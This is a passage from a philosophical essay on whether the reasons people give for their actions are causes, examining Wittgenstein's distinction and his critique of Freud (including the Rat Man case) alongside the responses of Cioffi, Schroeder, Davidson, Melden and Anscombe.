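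If that were right, Ana would be a well-placed witness who could still be wrong. Her statement would be of the same kind as Paul's but with better evidence behind it. Wittgenstein attacked this idea again in 1938, in remarks that Queloz discusses. A court expects a person to know why he acted, although nobody expects him to know the laws that govern his body and mind. Wittgenstein didn't think this expectation was based on the person's long experience with himself, since people usually state their reasons without hesitation and don't appeal to such experience.

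### Two orders of things

Wittgenstein had already drawn the distinction in his Cambridge lectures of 1932–33, where he called reasons and causes "two different orders of things" (*Lectures on Philosophy*, 1979, edited from notes by Alice Ambrose). He compared giving a reason with setting out a calculation. Someone who multiplies 13 by 25 can justify the answer, 325, by showing the working. An experiment might reveal what caused her to write down 325, but it could not justify the answer. Wittgenstein concluded that it is senseless to say someone has found a reason by experiment.

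He also imagines believing a scientific theory after eating clear soup. The soup may be a cause of the belief, but it is not a reason for it. The example is persuasive because nobody would offer soup as evidence for a theory. Ana's case is harder, because envy could be both the cause of her staying at home and the reason she would admit to if she were more candid.

Queloz takes an example closer to ordinary action from Friedrich Waismann, who recorded conversations with Wittgenstein. A train driver stops at a red signal and, when asked why, answers that the signal means stop. The cause may have been long habit or reflex-like pathways in his nervous system. He need not know about these, and mentioning them would not justify stopping the train. He cites the rule about red signals, which does justify it.

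The most radical remark in the lecture notes is about a man who enters a room and says he did so because there is a lecture. Wittgenstein asks how one knows that this is his reason, and answers, "The reason may be nothing more than just the one he gives when asked." In context, this is more modest than a claim that people can make anything their reason by saying it. Wittgenstein has just said that doing something for a reason may mean several things, and he goes on to describe a man who fixes a date by checking his diary and finding a free time. That man's reason is, in a sense, included in what he did. The man going to the lecture may have done nothing comparable, and may just have walked in, able to say why if anyone asked. If so, there was no earlier piece of reasoning for his answer to describe, correctly or incorrectly.

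### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A statement about what caused an act is a hypothesis, which agreeing experiences support and further experience could contradict.
2. A person needs no such experiences in order to know and state her own reason.
3. This difference comes from how we use the words, and not from how well people happen to know themselves. What a person sincerely gives as her reason is what we call her reason.
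4. So when a person states her reason, she is not putting forward a hypothesis about a cause.

Premise 1 is too strong if it means, as the *Blue Book* suggests, that we can only ever conjecture a cause. In an example Wittgenstein gives in another text, someone startled by a sudden light can say immediately, without repeating the experience, that the light made her jump. Schroeder (2017), in *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, accepts that the *Blue Book* is inaccurate here but thinks the argument doesn't depend on the mistake. He says electrodes in the woman's brain could conceivably have made her jump just as the light came on, so her statement could be false even though it was immediate. Premise 1 is then only the claim that evidence could always contradict a causal claim, however the speaker arrived at it.

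Queloz replies differently, arguing that people normally know their reasons directly but rarely know causes that way, so reasons can't be causes. This is less convincing, because a philosopher who thinks reasons are causes won't agree that people rarely know causes directly. On that view, whenever Ana knows her reason directly, she also knows a cause directly.

Premise 2 seems true, but a person can know something without gathering evidence for it and still be making a claim that evidence could refute. Ana doesn't need a series of observations to say that she had soup for lunch on Thursday, yet a receipt could prove her wrong. Similarly, when the pupil says that he picked up the sample and copied it, he is making a claim about the past, and a film of the lesson might show that he never touched it.

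Wittgenstein replies in his later writings that when I give my reason for something I did, I tell the other person something about myself. I don read the reason off from some other process going on at the time. Queloz puts this reply at the centre of his reading. Schroeder makes it plausible with the example of a woman who throws a snowball against a wall. A passer-by can't see the point until she throws another at a first-floor window and he realises she wants to attract someone's attention. Instead of throwing again, she could have said, "I want to hit that window." Both the second throw and the sentence express the intention she already had, and she doesn't have to inspect her mind to produce either.

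The example works well because the woman still wants to hit the window. Schroeder concedes that first-person authority strictly covers only the present. We extend it to the recent past because people can usually remember the circumstances and their views and preferences probably haven't changed. Once the woman has succeeded, she has to say what she would want if she had not, which is still easy a minute later. Lanzer would find it much harder to say what he had wanted at twelve. So the reply supports Ana's account more if Paul asks her on Friday than if he asks ten years later. It also doesn't guarantee that she is right about the events she mentions. If she says she looked up the train on Thursday afternoon and decided then, Paul may discover that she only bought her ticket on Friday morning. She might still have known about the train, but her story of how she decided would need correcting.

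### Is it really a rule of grammar?

The argument now depends on premise 3. Wittgenstein does little to support it in the *Blue Book*, where he says only that we shall see later that the statement about causes and motives is grammatical. He also quotes a common remark, "Surely I must know why I did it." But people tend to say this when someone has contradicted them, and it may show only that they feel sure.

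If the argument relied on that feeling, it would be a bad one. Queloz attributes such a reading to Nathan Hauthaler, who takes Wittgenstein to argue that people are certain of their reasons but can only conjecture causes, so reasons are not causes. A woman may know for certain who her father is and only be able to guess who a masked man is. Concluding that the masked man is not her father would commit what logicians call the masked-man fallacy. In the same way, Ana might be certain of her reason and unsure of the cause even if they were the same thing.

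Saying that Ana has authority about her reason, rather than certainty, still commits the fallacy if her authority comes from having a better view of something inside her. Queloz therefore argues that her authority comes from the meaning of the word "reason". We treat a person's sincere statement as deciding what her reason was, and anyone who did not would misunderstand how people talk about reasons. Wittgenstein says almost exactly this in Waismann's notes, that what we call the reason is what the person gives as his reason.

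Queloz argues that we would still have to defer to Ana about her reasons even if we had a very good brain scanner. He cites a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines a man who always guesses correctly what someone is silently saying to himself. To know that a guess was correct, we would need the thinker to confirm it. Queloz argues that the subject would also have to confirm the results of any instrument for detecting reasons.

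This shows that we would have to *begin* by relying on what people say, but not that we could never overrule them later. If a scanner's results matched people's own accounts in thousands of ordinary cases but contradicted Ana's account of the party, researchers would at least wonder whether she was wrong. Wittgenstein could reply that accepting the scanner's result over her account would change what they meant by "reason". That may be so, but we already reject sincere speakers' accounts now and then without a scanner, and we don't feel that we have changed the language.

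### Lies, bad memory and self-deception

Lies are not counterexamples to the argument, because premise 3 covers only sincere statements. Bad memory limits how far into the past the argument applies. Self-deception is a harder problem, because a self-deceived person is sincere in the relevant sense, yet we still say she is wrong about her reason.

Queloz calls a person's statement of her reason a *defeasible* criterion, meaning that it settles the matter unless something special defeats it. He thinks that self-deception is a derivative case, which we can recognise only from the wider context and against a background in which people's statements normally stand. This seems right about how we learn to talk about reasons, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are. Similarly, nobody could forge banknotes if there were no real ones, but knowing this doesn't help a shopkeeper tell whether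 the note in her hand is real. Paul could accept everything Queloz says and still argue that the two late nights are the sort of context that defeats Ana's statement.

Lanzer gave two explanations for getting up from the sofa, first delicacy and later fear, and as far as we know he was sincere both times. If his sincere statement decides what his reason was, we need to know which statement counts. We can't choose the later one just because it is later, since people also forget and come round to other people's views. The case for preferring it rests on how he shielded his face, which is evidence about behaviour. Lanzer himself offered the fear as a better answer to the same question. This counts against the Wittgensteinian reply that the fear was a cause of his getting up and the delicacy was his reason.

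So premise 3 is believable in the ordinary case, where the speaker is honest, the act is recent and nobody has grounds for suspicion. In that case, Paul would be wrong to ask Ana for evidence that the train was her reason. Once he has grounds for suspicion, the premise no longer gives him a reason to stop investigating.

Even in the ordinary case, step 4 leaves room for a separate question about causes. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, describes buying a bicycle when he wants to go on weekend tours, support the local shop and look sporty to his neighbours. He can honestly name the tours as his reason. But he can't observe which of these wishes caused the purchase, and for all he knows he would never have bought the bicycle without the neighbours. He concludes that in naming his reason he was not claiming to know a cause. Davidson would object that unless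 the tours helped to cause the purchase, they were only *a* reason for it and not the one he acted on. Queloz thinks Wittgenstein's arguments count against treating a reason as a kind of cause but don't entirely rule out a causal view, since explaining an act by its reason might still be a special sort of causal explanation. On any of these views, whether Schroeder would have bought the bicycle without neighbours to impress is a question about causes, so his sincerity about the tours can't answer it.

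## Wittgenstein's charge that Freud redescribes instead of discovering causes

For Wittgenstein, even if Ana's sincere word settles her reason for staying at home, the cause is still open to investigation. He thought Freud had confused reasons with causes. Freud would offer a patient an explanation and work until the patient could accept it. This may be a sensible way to find a reason, but Freud would then claim to have discovered a cause.

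Moore (1955) reports this charge in *Wittgenstein's Lectures in 1930-33*, based on lectures he had attended more than twenty years earlier. Wittgenstein told his students that one can ask of many claims in Freud's writings how far they are hypotheses and how far they are just good ways of representing a fact. He thought that Freud was constantly unclear about this, and that what sounded like science was really a "wonderful representation". One of his examples was Freud's comparison of a dream with a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words or parts of words. A dreamer who hears the comparison may decide that an absurd dream is worth puzzling over, but she won't learn from it what produced the dream.

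Wittgenstein meant this partly as praise. He made these remarks while discussing aesthetics, where he thought a good comparison was often what people needed.

### A bass that moves too much

Someone listening to an accompaniment says that the bass is too heavy and moves too much. According to Wittgenstein, she does not mean that she would enjoy it more if it moved less. That would be a prediction, which she could test by playing several versions and noting how much she liked each. He thought she was trying to bring the bass nearer to an ideal, although she has no ideal version to copy. If a friend asks what she wants, she can play another tune and say that the bass is right in that one.

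Wittgenstein's other musical example is Brahms's refusal to open his Fourth Symphony with two chords, as the violinist Joseph Joachim had suggested. Wittgenstein thought Brahms's reason was something more like "That isn't what I meant", not that the chords would fail to produce a certain feeling. One could help a listener see what Brahms did mean by playing her other pieces by him or comparing him with a writer of his time. Wittgenstein said reasons in aesthetics are "of the nature of further descriptions". The person giving them draws attention to something, or puts things side by side, until the listener hears what he hears. If she hears it and still doesn't like it, the discussion is over. Wittgenstein compared this with a court of law, where each side tries to clear up the circumstances of an act and hopes its account will appeal to the judge.

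A further description can still be mistaken. Someone who says the bass moves too much is wrong if it holds a single note for eight bars, and anyone can check this in the score. A critic could also mislead by playing only the pieces by Brahms that suit her argument. But the evidence is the music and whatever one can usefully compare with it. Nobody needs to know what was happening in Brahms's brain, or what kind of childhood makes someone dislike opening chords.

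Wittgenstein treated Darwin in a similar way. Darwin had explained why people show their teeth in anger by suggesting that their ancestors wanted to bite. Wittgenstein thought this did not explain enough, and that Darwin's work is satisfying because of the way it puts the facts into a system. So when he called Freud's work a representation, he was grouping Freud with a respected scientist. But Darwin also offered a hypothesis about how the facts had come about, and that hypothesis needed its own evidence, however well he had arranged the facts.

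### What Ana agrees to when she laughs

According to Moore, Wittgenstein spent most of two lectures on Freud's investigation of jokes. Freud thought that all jokes let people do covertly what would be unseemly to do openly. Wittgenstein replied that jokes need not have anything in common, because the word "joke" has "a rainbow of meanings". But he cared more about showing that even a successful explanation of this kind gives the reason for someone's laughter, not its cause.

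Suppose a colleague nods at the new brass plate on Ben's door and says it's the brightest thing in the office. Ana laughs. Paul suggests that she laughed because the joke let her enjoy an insult to Ben that she would never make herself. Ana thinks about it and says, "Yes, that's it."

Wittgenstein argues that an analysis like Paul's succeeds only if the other person agrees with it, whereas an explanation in physics doesn't need the agreement of the thing it explains. He concludes that Ana is accepting a reason for her laughter, not a hypothesis about its cause. He adds that she did not think of this reason when she laughed, and that we learn nothing about what was happening then by saying that she thought of it "subconsciously." On this view, Paul has pointed to the insult, as the listener did to the bass, and Ana now sees what was funny.

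That is plausible if the question is what makes the remark funny, but Paul was talking about why Ana laughed. She may have laughed because everyone else did and noticed the insult only when Paul mentioned it. Her agreement would then resemble the pupil's later justification for painting the patch red. Paul could learn more by finding out whether she laughs at the same remark about somebody she likes, and he could do this whether or not she agreed with him.

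Wittgenstein's argument also moves too quickly from the patient's agreement to the conclusion that the explanation gives a reason and not a cause. Suppose a smoker will give up cigarettes only if he believes they are causing his cough. His treatment succeeds only if he agrees with the doctor, but he is agreeing to a hypothesis about a cause. Wittgenstein needs the stronger premise that the patient's agreement makes the explanation correct. Freud did not consistently accept this premise. In a conversation that Syrigos quotes, Wittgenstein complained that Freud sometimes says the right analysis is the one that satisfies the patient, and sometimes says the doctor knows the right analysis and the patient is wrong. With Lanzer, Freud insisted on the wish for the father's death while Lanzer was still denying it.

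*Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’* (1990), by the philosopher Frank Cioffi, takes its title from Wittgenstein's verdict on what Freud's disciples had made of reasons and causes. Cioffi traces part of the trouble to Wittgenstein's use of the word "reason" in two senses. It can mean what people say when asked why they did something, or what an experience turns out to have meant to them once they have reflected on it. If someone had asked Ana straight away why she laughed, she might have said, "Because it was funny." She needed time and some help from Paul to give the insult as her reason. An argument that people can state their reasons without evidence fits her immediate answer much better than the one she reached with Paul.

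Cioffi (1998), in *Explanation and self-clarification in Freud*, borrows an example of the slower kind from a psychotherapist. A man has long suffered from a vague malaise. A friend tells him that he is bored with his job and unhappy with his wife, and that he stays where he is out of habit and fear of change. The man recognises this at once, and in one sense he had known it for years. The friend has put his dissatisfaction into words, as one might for a listener who senses that something is wrong with the bass but can't say what. But the friend has also told him why he stays, and he can be quite sure that he is bored without being a good judge of whether habit, fear or his mortgage keeps him in his job.

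### An unseen chair and an unfelt hatred

Wittgenstein had a separate complaint about the unconscious, which does not depend on anyone's agreement. According to Moore, he accepted that Freud had discovered previously unknown phenomena and connections. But he objected to Freud's talking as if he had found unconscious hatreds and volitions in the mind. He thought this led people to imagine that a conscious hatred differs from an unconscious one in the way a seen chair differs from an unseen one.

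Wittgenstein thought the words "felt" and "unfelt" work differently from "seen" and "unseen". A chair stays the same when nobody sees it. If hatred were like that, Lanzer's hatred of his father would have been in his mind all along, exactly like a hatred he felt except that he wasn't looking at it. Wittgenstein compared "felt" and "unfelt" with "blue" and "artificial". A blue flower is a flower of a certain colour, but an artificial flower isn't a real flower with some special property. Similarly, putting "unfelt" in front of "hatred" may change what "hatred" means.

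Wittgenstein also discussed the phrase "unconscious toothache", which a dentist might use for a decayed tooth that doesn't hurt. The phrase could be useful, but the dentist would not have discovered a pain that nobody feels. Ben-Moshe's *On Wittgenstein’s Notion of a Surveyable Representation* quotes a passage from the *Blue Book* in which Wittgenstein criticises both sides of the dispute over unconscious thoughts. He says that the objectors were really objecting to how the psychoanalysts described some newly discovered reactions, and that the psychoanalysts, misled by their own description, believed they had discovered more than the reactions.

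This doesn't rule out an unfelt hatred having effects. The decay in the tooth was there before the dentist looked, and it may cause an abscess. Freud could give up the hidden chair and say that by "unconscious hatred" he means whatever state made Lanzer recoil, reproach himself and pray as he did. Cioffi notes in *Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’* that Freud later came close to this. Freud wrote that he hardly dared to call the processes behind symptoms thoughts, and that we can't form any conception of an unconscious thought. But he also suggested that certain mystical practices might let people perceive the deeper regions of the mind, which brings back the hidden chair. And if he means only "whatever state produced the symptoms", he still has to explain why he calls that state hatred.

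### Persuasion and charm

In his 1938 lectures Wittgenstein gave a less favourable account of analysis. He suggested that when analysis leads people to say that their motive was "really" such and such, they have been persuaded of this and have not discovered it. He thought that sentences of the form "this is really this" persuade people to neglect differences. Freud's rule that every fear corresponds to a former wish does this. Lanzer found the thought of his father's death dreadful, and Freud told him that it was really a wish. To accept this, Lanzer had to disregard what seemed to him the most important difference between his fear and a wish, which was that he did not want his father to die.

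As Ben-Moshe points out, Wittgenstein said in the same lecture that he was persuading people too, by drawing their attention to differences. So he can't have thought persuasion was always a fault. Ben-Moshe takes him to object to persuasion that stops people from seeing other possibilities, which fits his remarks on the anthropologist James Frazer. Frazer claimed that people who stab an effigy believe they have hurt the person it represents. Wittgenstein answered that some may believe this, but others may simply feel an impulse to do it, as an angry man hits a table. He thought people had a very strong tendency to look for the one motive behind an act. Lanzer may have put the stone back partly out of hostility to his lady and partly out of irritation with himself.

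People also accept some explanations with little persuasion because they like them. Wittgenstein said in 1938 that the picture of subconscious thoughts has the charm of a secret cellar. In conversations with Rhees between 1942 and 1946, he said that Freud's view that all anxiety repeats the anxiety of birth had the attraction of a mythology, in which whatever happens now repeats something that happened long ago. A person who traces her troubles to one childhood scene can see her life as a tragedy, and Wittgenstein thought this might make things seem clearer and easier for her.

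An explanation can be charming and also true, but if its charm gives people another motive for accepting it, their acceptance is weaker evidence for it. In a remark Muench quotes, Wittgenstein goes further and says that nobody can show that the whole result of an analysis is not a "delusion". This is too strong if the result includes claims about events in a patient's childhood, since a relative or an old letter might confirm some of them.

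Wittgenstein's remarks on persuasion are also hard to reconcile with what he said about jokes. Franciotti (2017), in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Psychoanalysis*, discusses Donald Levy's objection that Wittgenstein contradicts himself by claiming both that the patient's agreement decides whether an explanation is correct and that the analyst imposes a mythology on the patient. Franciotti replies that the two claims are compatible, because the analyst first teaches the patient to think in psychoanalytic terms and the patient then agrees in those terms. This may well be how it happens, but if an analyst can train someone to give a certain answer, it is hard to maintain, as Wittgenstein does, that her reason is simply whatever she sincerely says it is.

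### A jigsaw or a canvas

Freud answered the suspicion that he was talking his patients into things by comparing interpretation to a jigsaw puzzle. If all the pieces fit, with no gaps, and the picture makes sense, the solver knows the solution is right.

Wittgenstein used a different comparison in a conversation that Syrigos quotes. Someone looks at a canvas with a hand, part of a face and some other shapes on it, arranged in a way that makes no sense and surrounded by blank space. A painter then adds an arm, a trunk and so on, until the viewer says he sees why the shapes are arranged like that.

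The pieces of a jigsaw were all cut from one picture. A painter who starts with only a hand has to make up the arm and the trunk, and another painter could give the same hand to a different figure. Freud's explanation of Lanzer's vow about the 3.80 kronen contains both kinds of material, some given and some added. Lanzer reported his father's gambling debt, but Freud supplied the mocking promise, on which much of the explanation depends.

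Wittgenstein said that a dreamer who accepts an interpretation dreams the dream again, in a sense. Syrigos takes this to mean that the dream itself changes and only traces of the original survive. If so, the dreamer may find the interpretation illuminating, but it can't simply be a report of what the original dream meant.

Free association doesn't remove the difficulty. In a case that Franciotti retells, a young man on a train misquoted a line of Virgil, leaving out the word *aliquis* ("someone"). When Freud asked for his associations, they went from relics and liquids to a saint whose dried blood miraculously liquefies, and ended with his fear that a woman had missed her period and was pregnant by him. Freud concluded that this fear had caused the omission. The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro objected that the young man could have reached the same fear from other words in the line,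 such as *ossibus* ("bones"), which leads easily to relics of saints. Wittgenstein had made the same point more generally, that someone preoccupied with something will arrive at it wherever he starts. The associations may well have revealed what the young man was worried about, but they don't show that his worry made him forget *aliquis*.

Syrigos defends Freud against another of Wittgenstein's complaints, that Freud never shows where an interpretation should stop. Syrigos argues that scientists also learn their work from examples, not explicit rules, and Freud's book on dreams analyses more than sixty dreams. This is a fair reply about how analysts learn to interpret, but the examples don't show that the method gives true results.

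Wittgenstein suggested how one might treat a dream scientifically. Someone could read the report of a dream, predict that the dreamer can be brought to recall certain memories, and see whether this happens. Syrigos doubts that one can separate the report from the memories so neatly, because people already select and interpret when they tell a dream. That is a problem, but an analyst could at least write down the prediction before asking any questions. If it came true, the analyst would also have to show that the questions hadn't suggested the memories.

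### What "he hated his father" could mean

Neither Moore's account of the lectures nor the remarks that Ben-Moshe and Syrigos discuss mention the Rat Man. Wittgenstein may have known the case, since Kroß dates an intensive study of Freud's other works to the 1930s, but none of these sources indicates that he discussed it. Applying his charge to Lanzer therefore goes beyond his own remarks. Cioffi does mention a link with the lectures on jokes in *Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’*. In the Rat Man case, Freud compares the omissions in obsessional thoughts with those in jokes.

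Freud might tell Lanzer, "You hated your father," and mean it as a further description. Lanzer had reported three thoughts: that his father's death might make a girl kinder to him, that it might make him rich enough to marry, and that one might murder one's father for the pleasure of sex. Freud would be saying that these thoughts belong together and sound more like those of a man who resents his father than of one who only fears losing him. He would make no claim about what Lanzer felt before he was six or what produced his symptoms.

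Freud could be wrong about this too. We would need to know whether Lanzer reported the thoughts accurately, whether Freud left out others that pointed the other way, and whether another description fits as well. Lanzer's own description fits the thought about money reasonably well, since a poor man in love may notice what an inheritance would do for him without wanting anyone to die. It fits the thought about murder less well. Lanzer's reaction also matters, because he might recognise the resentment once Freud had named it, like the man who was bored with his job.

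As a causal claim, "You hated your father" means that a hostile wish Lanzer had repressed in early childhood later produced his fears and self-reproach. This implies that without the hatred he would not have had those fears, or not in that form. Freud could not show this by grouping Lanzer's thoughts together, however convincingly. He would need evidence that Lanzer had been hostile to his father as a small boy, and that such hostility tends to lead to obsessional fears and is less common among people without them. It would also help if Freud had used the claim to predict something he did not yet know. Lanzer's agreement could not replace this evidence, because he did not remember the wish and could not observe what it caused.

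In ordinary conversation, people often mean something between redescribing behavior and identifying its cause. If Paul says that Ana has resented Ben for years, he expects her to be slow to help Ben and quick to notice his mistakes. He isn't making a claim about her childhood, but he is doing more than rewording what she has already done, because his expectations could turn out to be false. Davidson later argued that redescribing an act can also explain what caused it.

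### Miss Havisham's shoe

Wittgenstein sometimes said that one finds a cause by experiment. If so, a motive that someone merely acknowledges can't be a cause, because no experiment has established it. Cioffi objects in his *London Review of Books* review of *Wittgenstein Reads Freud*, by the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse. He asks what experiment could show that the Count of Monte Cristo hounded his former persecutors for revenge and not out of idle malice. It is also unclear how to test whether Shylock plots Antonio's death because of Antonio in particular or because he dislikes Christians in general.

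Cioffi's best example is Miss Havisham in Dickens's *Great Expectations*, who wears a wedding dress and only one white shoe. When readers learn that she was dressed like this at a terrible moment many years before, they conclude that the shock caused her strange habits, and Cioffi thinks they are right to do so without a controlled study. Dickens made the details fit, and real lives are less tidy, but the example shows why a match between someone's habits and their past can be good evidence of a cause. Hardly anyone wears one shoe by chance, and it is hard to think of another explanation that would also account for the dress. It is still a hypothesis that the shock caused her habits, but ordinary knowledge of her past is enough to support it.

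Cioffi complains that Freud's explanations regularly fall far short of this standard, although Freud insists they meet it. Parts of the Rat Man case come closer than others. The way Lanzer shielded his face fits a fear of being beaten fairly specifically, but Freud had no comparable evidence for the wish he attributed to Lanzer before the age of six.

Cioffi also thinks that people can learn something about causes by describing their own experience better. In *Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’* he imagines realising that throughout his life he has felt like an unprepared schoolboy, praying that the lesson will end before the teacher calls on him. Someone who realises this has found a further description of how he feels, and he may also be able to explain several things about him that puzzled other people, such as why he avoids meetings or refuses promotions. He could be wrong about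 some of these explanations, but it would be odd to say he had learned nothing about why he acts as he does.

Bouveresse defends Wittgenstein by attributing a more modest claim to him. In a passage that Franciotti quotes, Bouveresse says Wittgenstein holds only that explanations by reasons can't be reduced to explanations by causes, not that the two are incompatible. This is easier to believe, but it weakens the charge against Freud. If the two are compatible, Lanzer may have had a reason for getting up from the sofa that Freud could also cite in a causal explanation. Wittgenstein would then have to show that Freud lacked good evidence for the causal part. Bouveresse himself says the crucial question is whether Freud used appropriate methods to justify his causal claims, and Cioffi remarks that Wittgenstein says very little about those methods.

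### Psychoanalysis without causes

Hutchens (2011) argues in *Against Wittgenstein’s Reading of Freudian Psychoanalytic Methodology* that Wittgenstein misunderstood how Freud used hypotheses. Freud rarely claimed to have found laws of the mind. In "Instincts and their Vicissitudes" he wrote that scientists begin with rather indefinite ideas, adopt them as conventions because they relate to the material in a significant way, and then refine them. In "Mourning and Melancholia" he admitted that he did not have enough evidence for one of his hypotheses. Hutchens also thinks Wittgenstein knew little of Freud beyond *The Interpretation of Dreams*.

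That last point is doubtful, given the time Wittgenstein spent on jokes. Hutchens is more convincing about Freud's caution, which counts against Wittgenstein's remark that Freud would never have accepted being only partly right. But Freud could be cautious in a theoretical paper and much less so with a patient, as when he told Lanzer that they had to believe the exact opposite of what Lanzer had just said. Caution also doesn't show what kind of claim someone is making, since a critic can be just as tentative about whether the bass moves too much.

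Ben-Moshe thinks Wittgenstein saw a way for psychoanalysis to do without causal hypotheses. Wittgenstein used the term "surveyable representation" for an arrangement of familiar facts that lets people see how they are connected. He never applied the term to psychoanalysis, but Ben-Moshe argues from his remarks on Frazer, aesthetics and Freud that he entertained the idea that psychoanalysis could offer such arrangements. Psychoanalysis would then arrange psychological facts without explaining them, whereas experimental psychology explains those facts and philosophy examines psychological concepts.

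Ben-Moshe gives an example that closely resembles Lanzer's case, though he doesn't name him. A patient has obsessive thoughts connected with a fear that his father will die. Freud would look for an unconscious fantasy of killing the father and trace it to a failure to repress the Oedipus complex, a small child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other. On the descriptive view, the fantasy structures the patient's mental life and he expresses it in his behaviour, so it isn't hidden in a separate part of his mind. But he and the analyst can see it only after comparing his symptoms with much else in his life. They don't need a hypothesis about his early childhood. If rivalry with his father is still part of what the fantasy means to him, they can find it in the fantasy as it is now.

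This would free Freud from his weakest claims about Lanzer, including the wish before the age of six, but it is less clear that it would free him from making causal claims. If a fantasy structures a man's mental life, his life would presumably be different without it, and further evidence could refute that. Ben-Moshe also accepts that the descriptive view would require a new conception of treatment, and acknowledges an objection by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who asks why a troubled person should go to an analyst who makes no causal claims. Lanzer went to Freud for help with his obsessions. A clearer view of his own thoughts might have helped him, but saying that it did would be a causal claim.

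## Whether a reason can also be a cause

Wittgenstein's charge against Freud depends on distinguishing reasons from causes. In the 1950s several philosophers he had influenced went further and argued that the reasons people act on cannot be causes of what they do. On their view, someone who says that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013) give this example in *Reasons, actions, and the will* and credit Davidson with doing most to demolish the consensus. His argument appeared in the 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001).

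If Davidson is right, Ana is partly making a claim about a cause when she says she stayed at home because of the train, and she could be sincere and still be wrong.

### Having a reason and acting on it

For Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, principles, a sense of duty and passing fancies. Davidson says a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it would be worth doing. He calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason*. Ana, for example, wants a proper night's sleep before an early journey and believes that staying at home will give her one.

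So Ana's desire and belief would be the cause, not the train itself. This makes sense, because a train can't keep people at home if they have never heard of it. Confusingly, Davidson calls any explanation by a primary reason a "rationalization", but he doesn't mean, as Jones did, that the real motive lies elsewhere.

His main argument is that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Ana wanted to sleep before her train journey and also wanted to avoid watching people congratulate Ben at a party. She knew that staying at home would achieve both. She had known about the journey all week and still meant to go to the party. At five o'clock on Thursday she heard that the director would make a speech about Ben, and decided to stay at home. She then watched films until one in the morning.

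In this version of the story, Ana had two primary reasons and acted on only one of them. She had both wants and both beliefs, and both reasons favoured staying at home, so we can't use either fact to identify the reason she acted on. She wanted to sleep *and* she stayed at home, but she did not stay at home *because* she wanted to sleep. Davidson asks what must be added to turn the "and" into a "because", and answers that the primary reason for an action is its cause. On his account, Ana's wish to avoid the speech caused her to stay at home, and her wish for sleep did not.

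Paul could ask whether she would have gone to the party if there had been no train. This is often good evidence, but it isn't what makes a reason the one she acted on. Someone with two strong reasons might have done the same thing if either had been missing, even though only one of them moved her.

Davidson says that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best case for the causal view is that it alone promises to explain how reasons are connected with actions. An opponent can therefore answer this part of his argument by finding another satisfactory explanation.

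### An injury called a burn

Wittgenstein's followers thought a reason could explain an action without being its cause. When we learn someone's reason, we can redescribe what he did as repaying a debt, say, or insulting a rival, and an act that had puzzled us now fits a familiar pattern.

Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the act, but he denies that this prevents the reason from also being a cause. When we call an injury a burn, we redescribe it and also say what caused it. A rash that looked the same would not be a burn if a virus had caused it. Similarly, when Paul says that Ana was hiding from Ben's success, he redescribes her evening at home and may also be saying what caused it.

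So showing that Freud redescribed what his patients did doesn't let Wittgenstein conclude that Freud made no claims about causes. Freud's descriptions could still be wrong. Calling an injury a burn is wrong if nothing burned the skin, and Freud could be wrong in a similar way when he uses "You hated your father" to explain Lanzer's fears.

The American philosopher A. I. Melden gave a more detailed version of the alternative. A driver raises his arm to signal a turn. According to Melden, we understand this action by seeing its circumstances. The driver is approaching a turn, and he knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. Davidson replies that all this could be true and the driver might still have raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The circumstances show that he had a reason to signal, but not that he acted on it.

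Melden could add, for example, that the driver checked his mirror, held his arm out until he had turned, and would have been annoyed if anyone had waved back. It would then be hard to doubt that he was signalling. But Davidson would infer from the same facts that the wish to signal caused the movement. The two philosophers could therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether it shows that the wish was a cause.

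### Does the motive already contain the act?

Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a motive isn't logically distinct from the act it explains. We can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion that follows, but we can't describe Ana's wish to stay at home without mentioning staying at home.

Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events, however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but something still caused the fire. Also, the link between wanting and doing is weaker than Melden suggests, since a person can want to turn on a light without turning it on.

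A more worrying version of the objection is that if wanting something is only a tendency to act in certain ways, then explaining an act by a want is like saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson thinks even the remark about sugar tells us a little. He also points out that solubility shows itself in only one way, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and other actions. If Ana is envious of Ben, she may be cool towards him at lunch. Paul can look for such signs without relying on the absence he wants to explain.

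Another objection is that causes involve laws, and nobody knows a law from which it follows that Ana would stay at home. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that someone who says a man acted because of a threat isn't implying that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Davidson replies that he can be certain a rock broke a window, because he saw it happen, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thinks a causal statement implies that some law covers the case, but the law may describe the events in quite different words. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law linking events by the pages they were reported on. The laws covering human actions might be neurological and might not refer to reasons.

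But Davidson doesn't think anyone could refine our rough generalisations about reasons into precise laws. So even if reasons are causes, Paul can't calculate from Ana's wishes what she must have done.

### Anscombe and knowledge without observation

G. E. M. Anscombe, who had studied with Wittgenstein, argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did, assuming he could have bought what was on it. An expression of intention is more like the list than the record, so anyone who tests it as a report misunderstands it.

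Davidson considers the related objection that a person knows her own reasons infallibly, without observation or induction, and that nobody could know a cause that way. He denies that the knowledge is infallible. Suppose you poison Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. He says you may be wrong about which motive made you do it, particularly when one pleases you and the other doesn't.

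He accepts that people normally know their reasons without evidence, and that it generally makes no sense to ask them how they know. But he sees nothing to stop someone from knowing a cause in the same way. Wittgenstein's own example of the woman startled by a light suggests that people sometimes do.

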